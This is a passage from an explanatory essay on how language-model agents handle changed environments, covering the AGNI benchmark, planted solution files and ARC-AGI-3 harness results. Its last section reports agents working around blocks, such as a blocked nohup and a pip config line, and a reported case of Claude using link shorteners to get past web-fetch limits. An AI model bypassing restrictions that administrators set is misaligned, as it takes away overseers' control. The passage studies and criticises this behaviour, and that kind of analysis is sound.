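These checks remove changes that are harmless or impossible to overcome, which weakened many earlier tests. As a result, the gap measures what happens when a change matters, but not how often real changes matter. Since GPT-5.5 has to both write each change and solve the result, AGNI is unlikely to produce anything that GPT-5.5 has no terms for. Boult and colleagues' complaint about generators that work within their designers' vocabulary applies here too, although GPT-5.5's vocabulary is enormous.

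### Seven models on three test sets

The final test sets contain 140 pairs from Endless Terminals (ET-eval), 118 from TB-Lite and 87 from Terminal-Bench 2 (TB-2). Singh and colleagues gave each of seven models five attempts per task, with at most 32 turns per attempt. The table shows success rates on the original and changed tasks, in percent:

| Model | ET-eval | TB-Lite | TB-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
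| GPT-5.5 | 97.0 → 74.5 | 93.2 → 71.7 | 88.8 → 79.7 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 94.5 → 61.9 | 65.0 → 39.5 | 75.9 → 46.6 |
| Kimi-2.6 | 92.7 → 74.7 | 83.6 → 58.3 | 73.8 → 61.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 89.4 → 74.2 | 70.2 → 49.3 | 66.0 → 54.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.6 → 29.4 | 52.7 → 17.6 | 28.0 → 13.3 |
| Grok-4.20 | 71.9 → 35.5 | 48.3 → 16.6 | 40.0 → 16.6 |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 64.5 → 23.6 | 32.4 → 10.3 | 21.1 → 6.9 |
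| **Average** | **84.1 → 53.4** | **63.6 → 37.6** | **56.2 → 39.8** |

Every model got worse on every set, and performance on the original tasks poorly predicted the size of the drop. On ET-eval, GPT-5.4-mini started ahead of Kimi-2.6 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash but ended more than 12 points behind both.

The other models rarely avoided the changes by working differently, even though the changes targeted assumptions in GPT-5.5's runs. Between 91% and 99% of attempts on changed tasks touched the altered component, and very few attempts succeeded without touching it.

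More reasoning helped some models. GPT-5.4-mini's success on the changed ET-eval tasks rose from 41.5% at low reasoning effort to 61.9% at high effort. Kimi-2.6 did best at medium effort and scored about four points lower at high effort.

One of the TB-Lite pairs shows how a change can go unnoticed. The agent has to count the lines containing ERROR, WARNING and INFO in some log files. In the changed version, the files are encoded in UTF-16, which puts a zero byte between the letters, so an ordinary search for "ERROR" runs normally but returns a count of zero. In one run, GPT-5.4-mini treated the zeros as suspect, looked at the raw bytes, decoded the files and reported the correct counts of 4, 3 and 8. In another, GPT-5.5 also treated the zeros as suspect, but it repeated the same kind of search and concluded that the words weren't there. GPT-5.5 surely has a term for UTF-16, so a missing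 term can't explain the failure.

### From recognition to revision

Singh and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to label how far each ET-eval attempt got in dealing with the change. GPT-5.5 and Grok-4.20 make a useful comparison because they noticed trouble about equally often:

| Stage reached | GPT-5.5 | Grok-4.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized that something was unexpected | 80.6% | 80.0% |
| Diagnosed the changed condition | 78.5% | 55.3% |
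| Revised the strategy and got past the obstacle | 77.5% | 47.1% |

GPT-5.5's rate dropped by 3 percentage points between recognition and revision, while Grok-4.20's dropped by 33. Grok-4.20 repeated a failed approach at least once in 41% of attempts, compared with 10% for GPT-5.5. After one repeat, there was a 45% chance that Grok-4.20's next step would be another.

The comparison isn't entirely fair to Grok-4.20, which ran without extended reasoning while GPT-5.5 ran at high effort. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash also ran without extended reasoning and had the smallest gap on ET-eval, so reasoning effort can't fully explain the differences between models.

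Diagnosing a change before revising strategy seems to help agents considerably. Grok-4.20 completed the task 64% of the time when it revised its strategy after a diagnosis and 20% of the time when it revised without one. For GPT-5.5 the figures were 96% and 68%, and the other five models showed the same pattern. Some of the difference may arise only because some changes are easier both to diagnose and to fix.

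Still, the result supports the idea that characterization did little for SAIL-ON's agents because the program's eight types of novelty were too broad, whereas a diagnosis here has to identify the specific condition that changed.

GPT-5.5's failures tended to start earlier. In about a fifth of attempts, it never detected that anything was wrong. In one TB-Lite run, it built a login service and stopped after confirming that the finished file existed. The service could not start because an environment setting pointed it to a missing database script, but GPT-5.5 never tried to start it. In another run, it tried to start the service, read the error and fixed the problem.

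Singh and colleagues also tested instructions that stated the change without saying how to deal with it. These recovered 71.7% of the gap on average, and between 59% and 82% for individual models. At the average rate, a model that had fallen from 90% to 60% would recover to about 81.5%. Since the agents often saw evidence of the change anyway, most of the benefit probably came from not having to work out what had changed. The rest of the gap comes from the difficulty of working in the changed environment even when the agent knows what is different.

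### Training on changed environments

Developers might expect ordinary training on terminal tasks to make an agent more adaptable. Singh and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, with reinforcement learning on different sets of 8,000 tasks. In the last row of the table, the model also had to label each action as executing, inspecting, diagnosing, revising or verifying. The final column is the success rate on changed tasks divided by the rate on original ones.

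| Training tasks | Original ET-eval tasks | Changed tasks | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.3% | 7.1% | 20% |
| 8,000 ordinary tasks | 56.9% | 11.1% | 20% |
| 4,000 ordinary tasks and changed versions of 4,000 others | 56.2% | 27.6% | 49% |
| 4,000 tasks, each in both versions | 59.8% | 29.5% | 49% |
| The same, with labeled actions | 64.3% | 37.9% | 59% |

Ordinary training widened the adaptation gap from 29 to 46 points, but the model kept a fifth of its success in changed environments both before and after training (last column). This suggests that training improved its skill and left its adaptability about the same. Training on changed environments more than doubled the share it kept and barely reduced its success on the original tasks.

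One version of the training worked less well. It gave extra reward for trying new fixes after a failure, provided that the agent had first labeled an action as diagnosing or revising. The agent then diagnosed or revised within two steps of a failure 88% of the time, up from 32%, but its success on changed tasks fell to 25.1%. The reward depended on labels and on whether commands ran, and a wrong diagnosis gets the same label as a correct one.

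These results come closer than any in SAIL-ON to showing an agent getting better at handling novelty in general, because the test tasks and their changes were new to the model. But the same pipeline produced the training and test changes, so the model may have learned what AGNI's changes tend to be like. On TB-Lite, whose tasks come from a different source, success on changed tasks rose only from 2.7% to 5.0%.

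Singh and colleagues describe what they measured as a bounded form of adaptation. Their results don't establish that agents can cope with several changes at once, very long tasks or open-ended deployment. They also warn that using language models to write and judge the tests may introduce biases that their checks can't fully remove. GPT-5.5 is a particular concern because it wrote the changes, labeled the attempts and was one of the models tested.

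### Information that agents find and ignore

AGNI's changes obstruct the agent, but an agent can also miss an opportunity, such as the chest of ingredients in NovelGym. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (2026) made the opportunity hard to overlook by putting the complete solution to a task in the agent's environment, either as a file called solution.sh or as a command described in the help text. They counted how often agents came across the solution and how often agents opened or used it.

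| Benchmark | Attempts that found the solution | Attempts that opened or used it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | 79–81% | 37–50% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 53–98% | 6–17% |
| AppWorld (everyday tasks in simulated apps) | over 90% | at most 6.3% |

In AppWorld, the help text for a command stated that it "returns the complete solution to this task". The open model gpt-oss-120b read this text in 97.5% of attempts but used the command in 0.5%.

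Inattention seems to explain the low numbers better than honesty does, though an honest agent might have good reason to leave such a file alone, since using it looks like cheating. Engländer and colleagues used another model to review the agents' reasoning after each discovery. The review found no case in which an agent rejected the solution as a trap, and the reasoning usually didn't mention the solution at all. When the researchers put the solution into the prompt instead, the agents used it and solved far more tasks.

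On SWE-Bench, adding a dedicated file editor to the basic command line improved performance but made agents less likely to use a solution they had found. Engländer and colleagues suspect that agents apply a familiar tool directly when they have one and otherwise have to explore first. Raising gpt-oss-120b's reasoning effort from low to high increased its use of the solution from 11% to 37% on Terminal-Bench but barely increased it on AppWorld.

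They also tried three ways to train the habit, but none increased the agents' use of the planted solutions. In one attempt, they removed files partway through the example runs and put them back later, to imitate a changing environment. Singh and colleagues had more success with reinforcement learning, but they were training agents to respond to errors, which is a different skill because an error alerts the agent that something needs attention.

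The three models in these experiments were much weaker than the leading models of late 2026, and we don't know how often a current model would ignore the file. No AGNI results seem to be public for the successors of GPT-5.5 either, so the best evidence about newer models comes from a different kind of test.

### Games with unstated rules

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of turn-based puzzle games from ARC Prize, a foundation that tests AI systems on unfamiliar problems. Nobody tells the player the rules or the goal, so the player has to act, observe what happens, work out what counts as winning and then plan. People can solve all the games. The score depends on whether the player finishes and how many actions that takes.

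In spring 2026 the leading models could hardly play the ARC-AGI-3 games. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reports scores of 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Opus 4.7. One common failure was a "true local effect, false world model", in which a model correctly identified what an action did but inferred the wrong rules for the game.

By November the leading models had nearly solved the benchmark. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. Several smaller models still scored near the bottom. Inkling 2 Small, for example, got 2.55% on the games, although it got 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of puzzles that don't require interaction.

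Part of the rise came from the harness, the software that connects a model to the game. ARC Prize's standard harness carries forward only the notes a model saves. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did much better when the harness also preserved the model's reasoning between steps and compacted long histories. The next model, GPT-6 Astra, scored 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with one that has these features, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared that 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness.

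Even the fair comparison, 7.8% against 62.7%, shows a large improvement between successive models. Memory probably matters so much here because an agent that forgets why it rejected a hypothesis will have to test it again.

GPT-6 Astra's notes are particularly relevant to the problem of a fixed vocabulary because the model made up a shorthand for each game to record objects, rules and plans. In one game, it wrote "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" to record changes to two mechanisms it had named after their color codes. When ARC Prize let it run its own code in a maze game, it wrote a program that checked its predictions against what happened. With the fuller harness, it used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels.

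This goes well beyond what the SAIL-ON agents could do. Nobody gave the model a predicate for those mechanisms, and it coined labels that it could use in planning. But the labels combine familiar ideas such as extending and retracting, and ARC Prize designed the games to require only basic knowledge of this kind. The labels therefore don't show whether a model could form a concept that doesn't appear in human writing.

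The position paper *Sampling Is Not Curiosity* (2026) argues that current language-model agents don't investigate, because they vary their behavior at random instead of improving a predictive model as they go. A program that compares predictions with observations seems to be a counterexample, and Frieder (2026) describes another in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*. Frieder's agent, which runs an open model on limited hardware, tests hypotheses with short batches of actions and keeps files of confirmed rules and rejected ideas. It scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard of the 2026 ARC-AGI-3 competition. Frieder credits many design choices for the result, so it isn't clear how much the files contributed.

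The criticism may hold better for ordinary work. In an ARC-AGI-3 game, the player knows from the start that the rules are unfamiliar, so it doesn't need to detect a change and has no old strategy to give up. In the terminal tasks, however, the vocabulary is familiar and the usual strategy has always worked, so the agent has to realize by itself that this time it won't. ARC Prize adds that its games have deterministic rules and fixed goals, unlike most of the world. A model that can solve an unfamiliar puzzle may still accept a count of zero from a log file, and a test like AGNI's would be needed to find out whether it does.

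### Obstacles and prohibitions

So far, overcoming the change has counted as success. This can be a problem, as in the example of the agent whose output directory becomes read-only. Singh and colleagues write that the agent could adapt by restoring write access and then completing the task.

Whether an agent should restore write access to a read-only directory depends on why the directory is read-only, and the error message may not show the reason. If the cause is a configuration error, the user would want the agent to restore access. But if an administrator locked the directory to preserve files for an investigation, the same command would override a decision the agent had no authority to change.

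AGNI's categories don't distinguish forbidden actions from impossible ones. Its "constraints" cover which actions are "permitted or feasible", so a locked directory and a lack of disk space fall into the same category. Langley's description of environments, by contrast, separates physical constraints from social norms. AGNI also checks for cheating, but it looks for attempts to fool the grader or violate explicit requirements of the task, so the check doesn't cover restrictions that the instruction never mentions.

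Two of the worked examples are harder to judge than their scores suggest. In one, the agent has to start a server in the background, but a script blocks the usual command, nohup, with the message "Operation not permitted". The successful agent starts the server without nohup. In the other, the agent has to repair pip, Python's package installer, but a line in a system-wide configuration file stops pip from searching for packages. The successful agent deletes the line.

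An administrator could have good reasons for either restriction, such as keeping unreviewed software off the machine. The second agent's behavior is easier to justify, because it was instructed to make pip install packages again. The first agent had permission to run a server, but it had no evidence about whether the block was a fault or a policy.

An agent can look for clues such as whether the instruction covers the restricted thing, whether the restriction looks deliberate, and who else removing it would affect. It can often also take a cautious option, such as saving the output in another directory and telling the user. But any of the clues can mislead. AGNI's block on nohup was deliberate, as it appears, but its purpose was to test whether the agent would find a way around it.

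Asking is the most reliable method, but AGNI doesn't provide for it. The agent works alone, and if it stops to report that the directory is locked, the grader records a failure.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes real cases of the same ambiguity, or of agents that ignored it. In some, Claude worked around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee. In others, it used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Anthropic says the cases had minimal real-world impact, but *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company cut live web access for its internal evaluations.

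By AGNI's stages, the link-shortening looks like good adaptation because the agent met an obstacle, worked out what was blocking it and found another route to the same goal. A test that rewards only the last step would give this the same score as decoding a log file. Training on such tests could plausibly strengthen the tendency to work around restrictions, though Singh and colleagues did not measure that. They state that their evaluation doesn't show that an agent behaves safely, and that completing a task may involve violating operational constraints. They suggest building environments that test whether agents respect access boundaries.

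One way to do this is to create pairs of changed tasks that produce the same error for different reasons. In one version, the agent could find evidence that a restriction was accidental, and removing it would count as success. In the other, the agent would find a notice that someone had imposed the restriction on purpose, and only stopping or asking would count. An agent that gave up at every locked directory would fail half of these tasks, as would an agent that unlocked every one.

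Language-model agents have an advantage here over HYDRA or RAPid-Learn because they can read such a notice, but they may not act on it. In Engländer and colleagues' experiments, agents read a line of help text that offered the whole answer and nearly always continued what they were doing.
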